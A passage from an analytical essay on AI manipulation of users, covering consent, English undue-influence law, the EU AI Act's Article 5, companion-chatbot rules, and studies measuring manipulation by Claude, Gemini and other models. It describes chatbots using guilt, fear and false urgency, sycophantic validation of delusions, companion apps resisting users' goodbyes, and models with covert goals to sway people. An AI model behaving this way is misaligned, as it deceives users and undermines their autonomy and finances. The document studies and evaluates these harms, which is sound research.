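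Some philosophers reply that the user can ask people who have used companion apps. Paul accepts that this can sometimes make a choice rational, but thinks the choice is then no longer authentic, because it doesn't come from the person's own imagining. Others doubt that the experience is so hard to imagine, since most new experiences share something with familiar ones. The user has presumably had close friends and exchanged long messages with some of them. Villiger also cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than about familiar ones. This counts against treating transformative choices as a special case, though people could be equally bad at predicting both.

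Another reply is that how an experience feels often isn't decisive. This is convincing for the donor, who can care about how many people the money helps without knowing what it is like to be someone who gives away a tenth of their income. It is less convincing for the companion user, because she is paying mostly for how it feels to have a companion. Villiger himself defends Paul against this reply, arguing that the unknown value of an experience can always outweigh the values a person can assess in advance.

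Paul's own solution is that people can choose an experience to discover what it is like. Critics object that this doesn't help anyone choose between two transformative options. Paul's solution does still suggest a modest form of consent. Someone curious about life with an AI companion can agree to find out what it is like, but this doesn't mean she has agreed to stay in the relationship afterward.

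The dispute also arises in medicine. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon (2023), in *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine*, consider informed consent "unequal to the task" in such cases. Smith and Sisti, whom Villiger discusses, think patients can consent to psychedelic therapy if doctors use a more thorough consent process. They point out that psychotherapy can also change people deeply, and nobody concludes that patients can't consent to it. One reply is that psychotherapy works slowly, while a psychedelic drug may change someone's outlook in an afternoon.

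A long relationship with a chatbot, like psychotherapy, can change a person through many experiences that together transform her, though no single one does. Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd call such change cumulative. Because the change is slow, the user has many chances to stop, but there is also no obvious moment, like the morning of an operation, when anyone would think to ask for her consent.

Paul's argument doesn't show that consent to being changed is impossible. For Faden and her co-authors, consent requires substantial understanding, which a person can have without knowing exactly how an experience will feel. If consent required more, nobody could consent to psychotherapy or to having a child. But Paul's argument does weaken a company's claim that by signing up in January, a user accepted whatever she had come to value by June.

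### Coaches, therapists, religious teachers and role-play partners

People often let others change them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Patricia Greenspan suggests that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a relationship, and that these terms differ between relationships. The typical terms of four human roles give some idea of what an AI product would need.

| Role | What people usually agree to | What helps to keep it acceptable |
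|---|---|---|
| Coach | Pressure towards a goal they have chosen | The client sets the goal and can drop it |
| Therapist | Challenges to their beliefs and feelings, with results they can't fully foresee | Training, professional rules, outside supervision, and the aim of eventually ending treatment |
| Religious teacher | Teaching meant to change their values | An openly declared doctrine, and freedom to question it and leave |
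| Role-play partner | Pretence, including pretended emotions | Both know what is pretence, and either can stop it |

A developer can easily meet some of these terms by making the system state its aim, keep to a chosen subject and drop a role when asked. Other safeguards depend on people. A therapist whose patient gets worse can consult a supervisor, and a patient with a grievance can often complain to a professional body. But there may be no one reading a chatbot's conversations who would notice that a user has stopped seeing her friends.

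Like AI companies, coaches and therapists earn more if clients keep coming, which is one reason for having professional rules on when to end treatment. A religious group can declare its doctrine openly and still cut members off from everyone who might disagree with it, so openness about the aim isn't enough if the person has no one else to turn to.

The donor's assistant is most like a coach. A runner who asks a coach to be tough can't object to some early-morning nagging, and a donor who asked the assistant to push hard could reasonably expect appeals to conscience. But this donor asked only for arguments, so daily messages about children who will die without a larger pledge would need separate permission. Even a request to push as hard as possible would not cover invented statistics, because the donor could not have understood what they were agreeing to.

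The companion user's app is closer to a role-play partner. If she designed a character who pines for her, she has agreed to lines such as "I'm sad when you go", and an outsider has little reason to object to them. But she agreed to a story, and her weekly evening with friends is not part of it. A considerate human role-play partner who learned that she was cancelling plans for a character would step out of the role and tell her to go. If she asks the app to stop and it responds with more sad lines, she no longer has the control that makes role-play acceptable. Using the character's feelings to sell her a year's subscription also goes beyond the story, because she would be spending real money.

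### What continuing consent would require

Since early consent is poorly informed and later consent may be less independent, the best arrangement is probably to ask more than once and to make each answer as free as possible. In practice, an operator could do the following:

- State what the system is trying to achieve, on which subjects and by which methods, and ask again before changing any of them.
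- Let permission to persuade expire after, say, three months. The request to renew it should appear on a plain screen, not in the companion's voice, and never just after a goodbye.
- Show users at each renewal what they wanted at the start, in their own words, next to what they do now.
- Build in a pause before any large commitment. Faden and her co-authors mention a one-day waiting period as one rule that institutions use for medical consent.
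- Make leaving as quick as joining, let users take their conversations with them, and keep emotional appeals out of the process.

There is little evidence that such measures work. The disclosure experiments give some support to the first, but they didn't ask anyone to renew their consent. Users might soon start dismissing renewal screens, much as people rarely used the open panel of warnings in the DISARM prototype. The farewell tests by De Freitas and colleagues don't show whether people keep up their friendships better over several months when their app accepts their goodbyes.

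A researcher could test the effect of renewing consent by randomly assigning new users to either a single acceptance screen or a fresh request every month. The study would measure how many people narrow or withdraw their permission, and whether those who renew can say what they have agreed to. If nearly everyone renews within two seconds, an assessor can learn very little from the renewals.

The donor's record would be much better evidence of consent than the original request alone if it showed, for example, that they renewed the request twice, asked the assistant in the third month to stop telling stories about children, and got what they asked for. The companion user's record would be most informative if the app had asked her, on an ordinary day, whether she still wanted it to say it was sad. The investor's renewals would not show consent, however many there were, unless the operator had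 shown them the secret instruction.

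## Legal tests for influence without threats

The investor never agreed to the secret instruction, but proving this wouldn't automatically get their money back. They would also need a legal rule that entitles them to it, and the rules that might help test for quite different things. English courts can undo a transaction if one side abused the other's trust. The EU AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. California and China also regulate companion chatbots, mostly without requiring proof of manipulation.

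### Undue influence in English law

English courts can set aside a gift or contract for undue influence, which means that one person misused their influence over another to obtain it. The leading case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), in which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided eight appeals about wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts. Lord Nicholls, who gave the main opinion, wrote that influence is undue whenever the resulting consent "ought not fairly to be treated as the expression of a person's free will".

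Undue influence can happen in two ways. In the first, called actual undue influence, someone applies improper pressure, such as an unlawful threat. In the second, one person relies on another so much that she tends to agree to whatever he proposes, and he takes unfair advantage of this. The doctrine is relevant to chatbots because the second kind can occur without any pressure.

Normally the person who complains must prove the wrong. But abuse of trust leaves little direct evidence, so courts will infer it from two facts:

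- The complainant placed trust and confidence in the other party, or the other party had gained ascendancy over her.
- The transaction calls for an explanation, because the ordinary motives of people in that relationship don't readily account for it.

Once she proves both, the other party has to produce evidence that she acted freely. If he can't, the court concludes that he used undue influence. Lawyers call this presumed undue influence, but Lord Nicholls stressed that the presumption is only an inference from the evidence.

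Lord Nicholls thought dropping the second fact would be absurd, because courts would then have to presume that every child's Christmas present to a parent resulted from undue influence. The greater the disadvantage to the vulnerable person, the more convincing the explanation for the transaction must be.

In some relationships, including solicitor and client or doctor and patient, courts presume that one party trusted the other, and they don't allow the trusted party to dispute it. Relationships with software aren't among the recognised examples, so a user would probably have to prove that they trusted an assistant, and months of messages asking it for advice would help.

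### Gifts that nobody demanded

The classic case is *Allcard v Skinner* (1887). Miss Allcard joined a Protestant order called the Sisters of the Poor and took vows of poverty and obedience. Three days after becoming a member, she made a will leaving all her property to Miss Skinner, the head of the order. In the 1870s she also handed over railway stock. She later left the sisterhood and sued to get her property back.

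She lost at the first trial because the judge decided that she was a free agent. The Spectator reported in February 1887 that the court heard she was unusually intelligent, had taken good though not legal advice, and knew exactly what she had done. She had also spent years signing cheques that carried out the gift. A company could similarly defend its chatbot by arguing that the user was an intelligent adult who understood the terms and kept paying.

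The Court of Appeal disagreed and found undue influence, but it refused to return the property because Miss Allcard had waited too long after leaving the order. She knew what she was giving away, but that wasn't enough, because she had vowed to obey the woman who received it. Lord Nicholls put the point generally, saying that a person may fully understand a large gift and still be acting under someone else's undue influence.

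It is less clear whether the recipient must have done anything wrong. In *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002), the England and Wales Court of Appeal quoted a judge in Miss Allcard's case who said that courts intervene on grounds of public policy, not because the recipient committed a wrongful act. Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in his seventies, relied on his neighbour Susan Osborn for shopping and meals. He raised the idea of a gift several times, and in 1999 she received £297,005 from his investments, nearly 92% of his liquid assets. She asked whether he was sure but never told him the amount. Selling the investments also exposed him to almost £50,000 in tax.

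The trial judge believed that Pritler had meant to give her the money and let the gift stand. The Court of Appeal set it aside because nobody could show that he had made it "only after full, free and informed thought about it".

This is hard to reconcile fully with Lord Nicholls, who wrote that undue influence has a connotation of impropriety and means that someone has misused their influence. The two could be reconciled if accepting nearly all of a dependent man's savings without telling him the amount is itself unfair, whatever the recipient's motives. In that case, a court would ask whether the company behind a chatbot could fairly keep what it had gained, and wouldn't have to decide whether the chatbot or anyone at the company intended to manipulate the user.

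### Independent advice and the rule for banks

The most familiar way to rebut the presumption is to show that the person had independent advice, but the advice has to be good enough for the purpose. In *Inche Noriah v Shaik Allie Bin Omar* (1928), a solicitor had established that the donor understood the deed and entered into it freely. But he hadn't found out that it gave away almost everything she owned, and he hadn't told her that a will would be a better way to do what she wanted, so the gift failed. The judges added that legal advice isn't the only way to rebut the presumption, and a later court held in *Hart & anr v Burbidge & ors* (2013) that it isn't always sufficient.

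*Niersmans v Pesticcio* (2004) explains that advice must be relevant and effective in freeing the donor from the influence. An accountant who compares pension fees for the investor without knowing about the secret instruction is in a similar position to the solicitor of 1928. The companion app user has a different problem, because a friend could explain the price and the cancellation terms perfectly without making her feel any less guilty about leaving the app.

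*Etridge* also confirmed and clarified a rule from an earlier House of Lords case, *Barclays Bank v O'Brien*, for parties that exert no influence themselves. Whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, the bank must take reasonable steps to make sure she understands the practical implications, usually by getting confirmation from a solicitor that he has advised her. The bank usually can't know how the husband got her to sign, and Lord Nicholls thought it neither desirable nor practicable for banks to investigate. He expected that many wives would be outraged if they tried. The rule also covers husbands who guarantee their wives' debts, and unmarried couples if the bank knows about the relationship. A bank that skips these steps risks losing its security if the partner did use undue influence.

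The trigger for a bank's duty to take precautions is deliberately easy to check. *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025) concerned a couple who remortgaged a property for £384,000. The bank knew that £39,500 of the loan would pay off the man's own car loan and credit card. Three lower courts treated the loan as joint borrowing, which meant the bank had no such duty. The UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a bank must take precautions if any part of a loan pays one partner's debts, unless that part is trivial. It rejected a test that would have required lenders to weigh the purpose of each loan as a whole, partly because lenders can't judge how much influence one partner has over the other.

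### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Undue influence concerns one transaction at a time. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act instead makes it illegal to sell, supply or use certain AI systems. According to Radel-Cormann, of the European Audiovisual Observatory, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Anyone affected can complain to a national authority, and fines can reach €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

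The European Commission explains how it reads the article in its *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. Besides the sale, supply or use of an AI system, an authority has to establish three things and a plausible causal link between them.

For the ban to apply, the system must use a technique that is either subliminal, meaning people aren't conscious of it, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The Commission says the ban also covers influence that people notice but can't control or resist, so the companion user's case isn't excluded just because she can read the sad message.

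The technique must also substantially distort behaviour. The system has to appreciably reduce a person's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead to "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". In the Commission's view, an informed decision requires knowing the available options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. An authority would normally consider the average member of the group the system targets. If the system tailors its influence to individuals, the authority can consider a particular user instead, which suits a case based on six months of private conversation.

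Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can affect someone other than the user.

Article 5(1)(b) requires exploitation of a vulnerability instead of a prohibited technique. The vulnerability must come from the person's age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. An authority must still show that the system distorts behaviour in a way that makes significant harm likely, but the provision doesn't separately mention an impaired ability to make an informed decision. It could therefore apply to a system that gives a child accurate information but exploits the child's inexperience. Loneliness isn't on the list, so the companion user would need to fit one of the listed categories.

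### Does the ban require intention?

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation covers "purposefully manipulative" techniques. The European Commission takes this to include techniques that are designed to undermine free choice or that objectively aim to, although the word "purposefully" suggests that someone must have meant to manipulate people. On the Commission's reading, the ban applies even if the system learned manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earned approval in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The article covers systems that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so a company's intention to do this is enough but not necessary.

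However, the Commission doesn't consider a system's manipulative behaviour a purposeful technique if it is "merely incidental" and the provider took appropriate precautions against significant harm that was reasonably likely. An authority assessing the inventor's case would therefore need to know what the provider had done about sycophancy. If the provider had tested for it and reduced it, the inventor's 300 agreeable replies might be incidental. An operator that used automated tests to choose whichever farewell message kept people longest would have a much harder time making that defence, even if no employee ever read the winning message.

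A court could still give "purposefully" more weight than the Commission does. Radel-Cormann notes that the guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission says the prohibitions should have a narrow scope because the fines are so high. The article's wording supports the Commission fairly well on effects, since it includes "the effect". The Commission's argument that a technique can be purposeful without anyone having a purpose is more open to challenge.

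### How small harms add up

Few single messages cause significant harm, so how the law applies to a long relationship depends heavily on whether small harms are counted together. The European Commission says that psychological harm may accumulate and may not be apparent at first. To judge a harm's seriousness, authorities should consider the cumulative effect of several actions, how long the harm lasts and whether it is reversible. Brief, reversible effects may matter less, unless they occur often.

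Missing one evening with friends would do the companion user trivial harm, but if she missed 25 in half a year, she could lose friendships that are hard to rebuild. An authority could treat this as one growing harm to one person. It would be harder to establish significant harm by adding up ten minutes lost by each of a million users. The Commission considers scale relevant, but the effects on individuals must still be material and significant.

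Small financial losses can also accumulate. An extra charge of 1% a year on the investor's pension would reduce a lump sum by about a quarter over 30 years.

Adding up harms still requires showing that the app caused them. If the companion user missed 25 evenings and would have missed 20 of them anyway because of a new job, the app accounts for five. Under the Commission's reading, the article works like a product safety rule, so an authority can act on harm that is reasonably likely without waiting for it to happen. This helps a regulator assessing the app more than it helps someone trying to establish what the app did to this user.

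### Laws on companion chatbots

Proving all of this is laborious. A legislature can avoid much of the work by regulating features of the product.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires the operator of a companion chatbot to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might take it for a human. Operators must also have a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know are minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. A court can check whether the reminder appeared without deciding how it affected the user's autonomy.

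In December 2025, China's internet regulator published a draft of the country's 2026 rules on human-like interaction services. The draft went further on dependence than the final rules. It prohibited providers from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal, and it called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Companion services also had to offer an easy way to leave and could not obstruct users who wanted to go. The draft also banned emotional manipulation.

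The Californian law gives the companion user little protection, because she is an adult who already knows she is talking to an AI. The Chinese draft fits her case better, especially its rule on leaving. An app that ignores a goodbye and keeps talking, as a few did in De Freitas and colleagues' tests, might well break that rule, but one that says it is sad and then lets her close the window probably wouldn't.

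Rules like these are easy to enforce, but compliance is weak evidence of whether a system manipulates its users. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, a prominent AI label made no difference to how far a chatbot changed people's minds. A break reminder may do more because it interrupts the conversation, but users could get used to that too. An assessor should treat a missing notice as a fault in its own right, but should not accept a notice as a defence to a charge of manipulation.

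### The investor and the companion user

English and EU law wouldn't normally both apply to the same purchase, but it is useful to try both on the same facts.

The investor has a fairly good case for undue influence, although not mainly because of the presumption. Buying a pension at a normal price is ordinary, so it hardly calls for an explanation. But Lord Nicholls said a complainant can succeed without the presumption, and gave the example of a husband whose wife trusts him with their finances. If he puts his own interests first when he chooses for both of them, he abuses his influence and fails in his duty of candour. An operator that offers financial guidance while secretly favouring a product looks rather similar. However, an English court would first have to accept that trusting an assistant can amount to trusting the company behind it, which the operator would surely contest.

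The investor might succeed even if the pension is a good one, because a complainant doesn't have to show that the transaction was disadvantageous. It seems the investor also wouldn't have to prove that they would otherwise have bought something else. *Undue Influence* (2002), a note in a Singapore law journal, reports that the Court of Appeal rejected that requirement soon after *Etridge*. Article 5, by contrast, requires a decision that the person would not have taken otherwise.

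Under Article 5, the assistant's true statements aren't a complete defence. The Commission points out that the EU's Court of Justice has accepted, in consumer law, that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. But if the pension suits the investor, there is no harm, and the ban doesn't apply. The investor would have a stronger case under the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices, which the Commission uses as a guide to Article 5. Under those rules, a practice need only be likely to change an average consumer's decision to buy.

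The companion user, by contrast, can probably show that she depends on the app, but her liking it is an obvious explanation for buying a year's subscription at the usual price. Expressions of sadness also fall far short of the unlawful threats that count as actual undue influence. Her case would look stronger if she had spent most of her savings on virtual gifts for the character. The evenings with her friends wouldn't count, because she didn't transfer them to anyone.

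Those evenings can count under Article 5. One of the Commission's examples is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it and encourages addiction-like behaviour, but the possible harms in that example include suicidal behaviour. If the companion user is just seeing less of her friends, an authority might not consider the harm significant. Her case is much stronger if isolation has made her seriously depressed and the timing suggests that the app contributed.

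| | Undue influence | Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Investor whose pension suits them | Fairly good case, if the court accepts that the operator abused their trust | Probably fails, because there is no significant harm |
| Investor who pays far too much | Stronger, because the purchase now calls for an explanation | Possible, if they would otherwise have chosen another product |
| Companion user who sees less of her friends | Weak, because the subscription is an ordinary purchase | Doubtful, because the harm may be too small |
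| Companion user who becomes seriously depressed | Still weak | Possible, if the app helped to cause it |

Neither legal test matches manipulation exactly. English courts come closer to judging process harm, while Article 5 also requires outcome harm. The investor could therefore win in England and lose under Article 5 without either decision-maker misunderstanding the facts.

### What an assessor can borrow

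The presumption would be useful outside court because it starts from facts that an outsider can often establish. An assessor would look for heavy reliance on a system and a commitment that ordinary motives don't easily explain, then ask the operator to account for the commitment. It is fair to ask this of the operator, who holds the instructions, test results and training records. The donor's pledge of 10% might call for an explanation, and the operator could give a good one if the record showed that the donor had asked for the arguments and the operator gained nothing from the gift.

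An unanswered presumption of undue influence is a stronger reason to return property than to blame the recipient. According to Estates Gazette's report on the Pesticcio case, the court intervenes as a matter of public policy, not because the recipient acted dishonestly. An assessor who borrows this method should therefore say only that the operator has failed to explain the commitment, unless there is further evidence that it manipulated the user.

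Regulators could also copy the rule for banks. Whenever an assistant that a person has confided in for months recommends something that earns its operator money, the operator would have to offer independent advice before the user commits. Nobody would need to read the conversations to know that the duty applied. But such advice can become a formality. In *Etridge*, the wives' lawyers complained that solicitors' advice was often so perfunctory that the system was a charade. For the advice to be useful, the investor's adviser would need to see the secret instruction, and the companion user's adviser would need to talk to her about more than the price.

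The doctrine is of little help with beliefs. Miss Allcard's judges could decide whether her gifts should stand without deciding whether her faith was her own. A court can order the return of railway stock, but it can't restore the inventor's earlier opinion of his colleagues. He gave the operator nothing when he resigned, so there is no transaction between them to set aside. The test of ordinary motives would also work badly for opinions. Most large gifts to a trusted adviser deserve scrutiny, but treating every unusual belief as suspicious would count against religious converts and political dissidents.

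The limit on late claims that defeated her case doesn't apply here either. Courts impose it partly because reopening old transactions becomes unfair over time. An assessor who only wants to know what happened has no such reason to ignore a user who took five years to complain.

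## What conversation records can show

Courts infer undue influence partly because an abuse of trust leaves little direct evidence. A chatbot, however, leaves a transcript of everything it told the user, so an assessor could read all 300 of the inventor's conversations. Nobody can read the millions of conversations people have with chatbots every day, so researchers have language models rate them, which gives some idea of how common worrying conversations are. But experiments show that the wording of a conversation is a poor guide to its effect.

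### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product.

The researchers looked for what they call situational disempowerment, rather than trying to measure manipulation. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. In the researchers' example, someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic growth above nature when nature matters more to them, or draft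 a public comment for them that doesn't express their view.

The definition concerns what happens to the user, so it doesn't require anyone to intend or conceal anything. An assistant that is honestly wrong about the forest also disempowers the person. But the definition leaves out manipulation that moves people towards their own values. The man who manipulates a woman into sticking to her decision to leave an abusive partner doesn't disempower her, as long as he tells her nothing false.

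A transcript seldom shows what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to a doctor's power to control prescriptions and shape how patients understand their own health, which she has whether or not she misuses it. They rated three kinds of potential distortion in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Potential distortion | Moderate | Severe |
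|---|---|---|
| Reality: the assistant may distort what the user believes | It validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information | It confirms delusions or invents information |
| Value judgement: the user lets the assistant judge what is right | The user regularly asks it for moral verdicts | The user systematically hands moral judgement over to it |
| Action: the user lets the assistant make value-laden choices | The user repeatedly asks what to do about significant matters | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

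The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors", which they expected to make disempowerment more likely: treating the assistant as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it in daily life, and vulnerability, for example during a crisis. None of these is harmful in itself, since people often have good reason to treat an expert as an authority. Both potential and actual distortion became more common, mostly steadily, as each factor became more severe.

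### How good the ratings are

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. In tests, the first step kept almost 90% of the conversations rated moderate or severe on any scale, so the study probably misses about a tenth of them. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's rating.

That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a rater who answered "mild" every time on the four-level scale would be within one level of the truth in every conversation that wasn't severe. It also counts confusing moderate with severe as agreement, although the study's best-known result depends on that distinction. Sharma and colleagues say they offer a broad view rather than precise estimates. For instance, their search for users who treat Claude as a master also picked up users who made Claude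 call them master.

### How often distortion appears

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. It was the most common of the three kinds at the severe level. At this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. Signs of severe vulnerability appeared more often, in about one conversation in 300.

The rate varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with roughly 5% on health and under 1% on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. The 8% isn't directly comparable to the 0.076% because it includes moderate ratings and all three kinds of distortion.

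Potential reality distortion came mostly from agreeing with beliefs that users brought to the conversation, and rarely from inventing facts. In one group of severe conversations, Claude accepted workplace interactions, technical glitches and coincidences as proof of a plot, and the user's suspicions grew over 30 to 50 exchanges or more. The inventor's case is similar but milder. His theory is questionable rather than delusional, so a rater might well rate all 300 of his conversations "moderate".

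The researchers also searched for signs that distortion had actually happened. They found actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actual action distortion in 0.018%. For example, some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say that they regretted it and that it hadn't sounded like them. Both rates are probably lower bounds, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the assistant. But these signs don't establish how much the assistant contributed, since a user who thanks Claude for confirming a conspiracy theory may already have been just as sure of it.

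To find out whether users like such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Those with signs of actual reality distortion did too, but users gave far fewer thumbs up to those with signs of actual action distortion, and these signs often include regret. A person who has adopted a false belief usually doesn't know it is false, so an assessor would learn little from a good rating by the inventor. Users may also have given good ratings because they liked the warmth of these conversations. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the user would have rated a more sceptical one.

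In the same sample, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether the models changed, the users changed, or different users started leaving ratings.

### One conversation at a time

This study's main weakness for judging a long relationship is that it treats every conversation separately. The inventor's 300 conversations would look the same in the data as single conversations with 300 different people.

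The published rate of 0.076% therefore can't be converted into a share of users. Suppose every user has 300 conversations. If the severe conversations were spread randomly across users, about 20% of users would have at least one. If a small group of users had nothing but severe conversations, and no one else had any, the share would be only 0.076%. The true share is presumably somewhere in between.

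The ratings also fit our other cases badly. A rater who saw only the investor's transcript would find accurate information and probably choose "none". None of the three kinds clearly covers an app that says it is sad. The companion user's attachment would count as an amplifying factor, but she doesn't ask the app what to believe or do. The donor's case looks most like rational persuasion, but it could get the worst rating of the three cases. If the donor asked each month how much they ought to give and accepted the answer, they would be letting the assistant make a moral judgement for them.

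### Do manipulative messages work better?

Records of ordinary use can't show what people would have believed otherwise, but experiments with a comparison group can, at least on average. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine of them, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, and the researchers assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

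- They chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of winning them over to one side and instructions to use specific manipulative cues.
- They chatted with the same model, which had the covert goal but no instruction to use the cues. The researchers told it not to deceive people or invent information.
- They read cards with one-sided arguments and didn't talk to an AI.

The eight cues come from the list of mechanisms by El-Sayed and colleagues. They are appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity.

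The researchers distinguish propensity, how often a system uses manipulative tactics, from efficacy, how much its influence changes beliefs or behaviour. They use propensity as a stand-in for process harm and efficacy as a stand-in for outcome harm.

To measure efficacy, the researchers asked for people's views on a 100-point scale before and after, and recorded whether each view had grown stronger or flipped to the other side. They then offered people a chance to act. In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition and give up part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they could ask to see a financial adviser and stake a smaller bonus on their chosen investment strategy. In the health experiments, they could ask to see a health adviser and trade their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups and products were fictitious, but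 participants thought they were giving up real money, so these measures are more relevant to the donor and the investor than a change of opinion would be, though $3 is far less than 10% of an income.

A language model then searched the policy chats for the cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses when Gemini was told to use them, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only the covert goal. A system can therefore use these tactics without being told to. The 8.8% rate isn't an estimate for ordinary assistants, because no group talked to a model without a covert goal. It also can't be compared with the rates for Claude, which are per conversation, not per response.

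### Propensity and efficacy can come apart

In the policy experiments, both groups that talked to the AI changed their views and signed the petition more often than the people who read the cards. The researchers found no significant difference between the two AI groups, even though the model used the cues more than three times as often with one of them. This suggests that the cues did not cause most of the change.

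In finance, telling the model to manipulate made people more likely to strengthen a view they already held, but it didn't significantly increase flipped views or staked bonuses. In health, it led to more flipped views, but the model with only the covert goal strengthened people's views less often than the cards did. More manipulation therefore sometimes came with a larger effect and sometimes didn't. The tests could have missed a small difference, and the researchers counted cues only in the policy chats, so the comparisons in finance and health are based only on the instructions given to the model.

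Individual cues had mixed associations with the results. People changed less in chats where the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more in chats where it maligned others or made users doubt their surroundings. Guilt may put people off, or the model may appeal to guilt because someone has already resisted its better arguments. The researchers didn't assign individual cues at random, so the experiments can't separate these explanations. They also didn't correct these results for the number of associations they tested.

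Twenty-two of 24 comparisons between participants in India and those in the UK or the US also showed a significant difference, so evidence about users in one country may not hold for users in another.

If an assessor counts 50 guilt appeals in the companion user's transcripts, that is good evidence of how the app treats her but weak evidence that the appeals kept her at home. The absence of an effect wouldn't rule out process harm, either. None of the nine experiments covered companionship, so, like the farewell experiments, they don't show whether guilt works on someone attached to a companion.

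### Manipulation detectors and belief change

Software that looks for manipulative text has a similar problem. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), by Jocelyn Shen and colleagues at MIT and Carnegie Mellon University, compared four existing detection methods with measured changes in belief. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *Measuring Models' Manipulation*, more than 1,000 people chose a personal problem, such as loneliness, and rated a related statement, such as whether AI can provide emotional support. They discussed the problem with GPT-4o for five to ten turns and then rated the statement again. The model's instructions served the user's interests, someone else's or nobody's in particular, depending on the version of the experiment.

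When the instructions served someone else's interests, the median belief moved by only 3.3 points out of 100, but the standard deviation was about 22, so some people's beliefs changed a great deal. None of the four detectors reliably identified these people. The best had a correlation of 0.137 with the size of the change, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Another, AI-LieDar, had a correlation of 0.007.

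The detectors look for manipulative wording, which can be present whether or not it succeeds, so this result doesn't prove that they fail to detect it. It does mean that a flag can't substitute for evidence that the user was influenced, and that the absence of flags doesn't rule out influence. According to the summary in DeepLearning.AI, people may recognise and reject an obvious tactic but be influenced by a gentle, personal suggestion.

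Language models did better when the researchers gave them the whole conversation and asked them to estimate the user's final belief. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.44 with the actual changes. Information about the user's personality and values didn't consistently help.

One reason may be that the whole conversation includes the user's replies. In the experiment reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, people who more often went along with what the agent said tended to shift their beliefs further towards its hidden aim (a correlation of 0.28). The length of the conversation made no detectable difference. People who confronted the agent about its intentions tended to change their beliefs less in either direction. These are only associations, and they are partly to be expected, since someone who replies "good point" is already saying that the point persuaded them. They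 still suggest that an assessor should read the inventor's side of his conversations as carefully as the assistant's.

### Tests with simulated users

Studies with real people are slow and expensive, and deliberately exposing people to serious manipulation would be unethical. Many benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) therefore use another language model to play the user. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models this way in 1,000 situations, such as choosing a financial product or asking for emotional support.

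Each conversation lasted four turns. The tested model received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, and wrote private thoughts before each reply. GPT-4o, an older model, played the user. A second copy of GPT-4o read the replies and the private thoughts, and scored 15 manipulation strategies from 0 to 10. Four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2) averaged more than 30 points out of 150, significantly more than the other nine.

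Every model faced the same situations, so the benchmark is useful for comparing models and testing changes to their instructions. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to respect the user's autonomy and give complete information, its average score for emotional blackmail fell by 1.03 points and its score for encouraging dependence by 1.41. A regulator could use tests like this to check whether the companion app's developer could easily have made the app less manipulative.

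The benchmark is much less informative about effects on people. Its main result on effects is a correlation of −0.89 between a model's manipulation score and the simulated user's resistance. But the researchers told the simulated user to waver 30–60% of the time when the model targeted one of the user's weaknesses. The same judge also gave both scores after reading the same conversation, so noticing a lot of manipulation may have made it more inclined to see the user as giving in.

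The judge's instructions probably raised the manipulation scores too, because they required it to treat even one extra sentence of empathy as possible manipulation and not to give zeros lightly. After the researchers adjusted for differences in how human annotators scored, the correlation between human and automated scores was 0.459, which is only moderate agreement.

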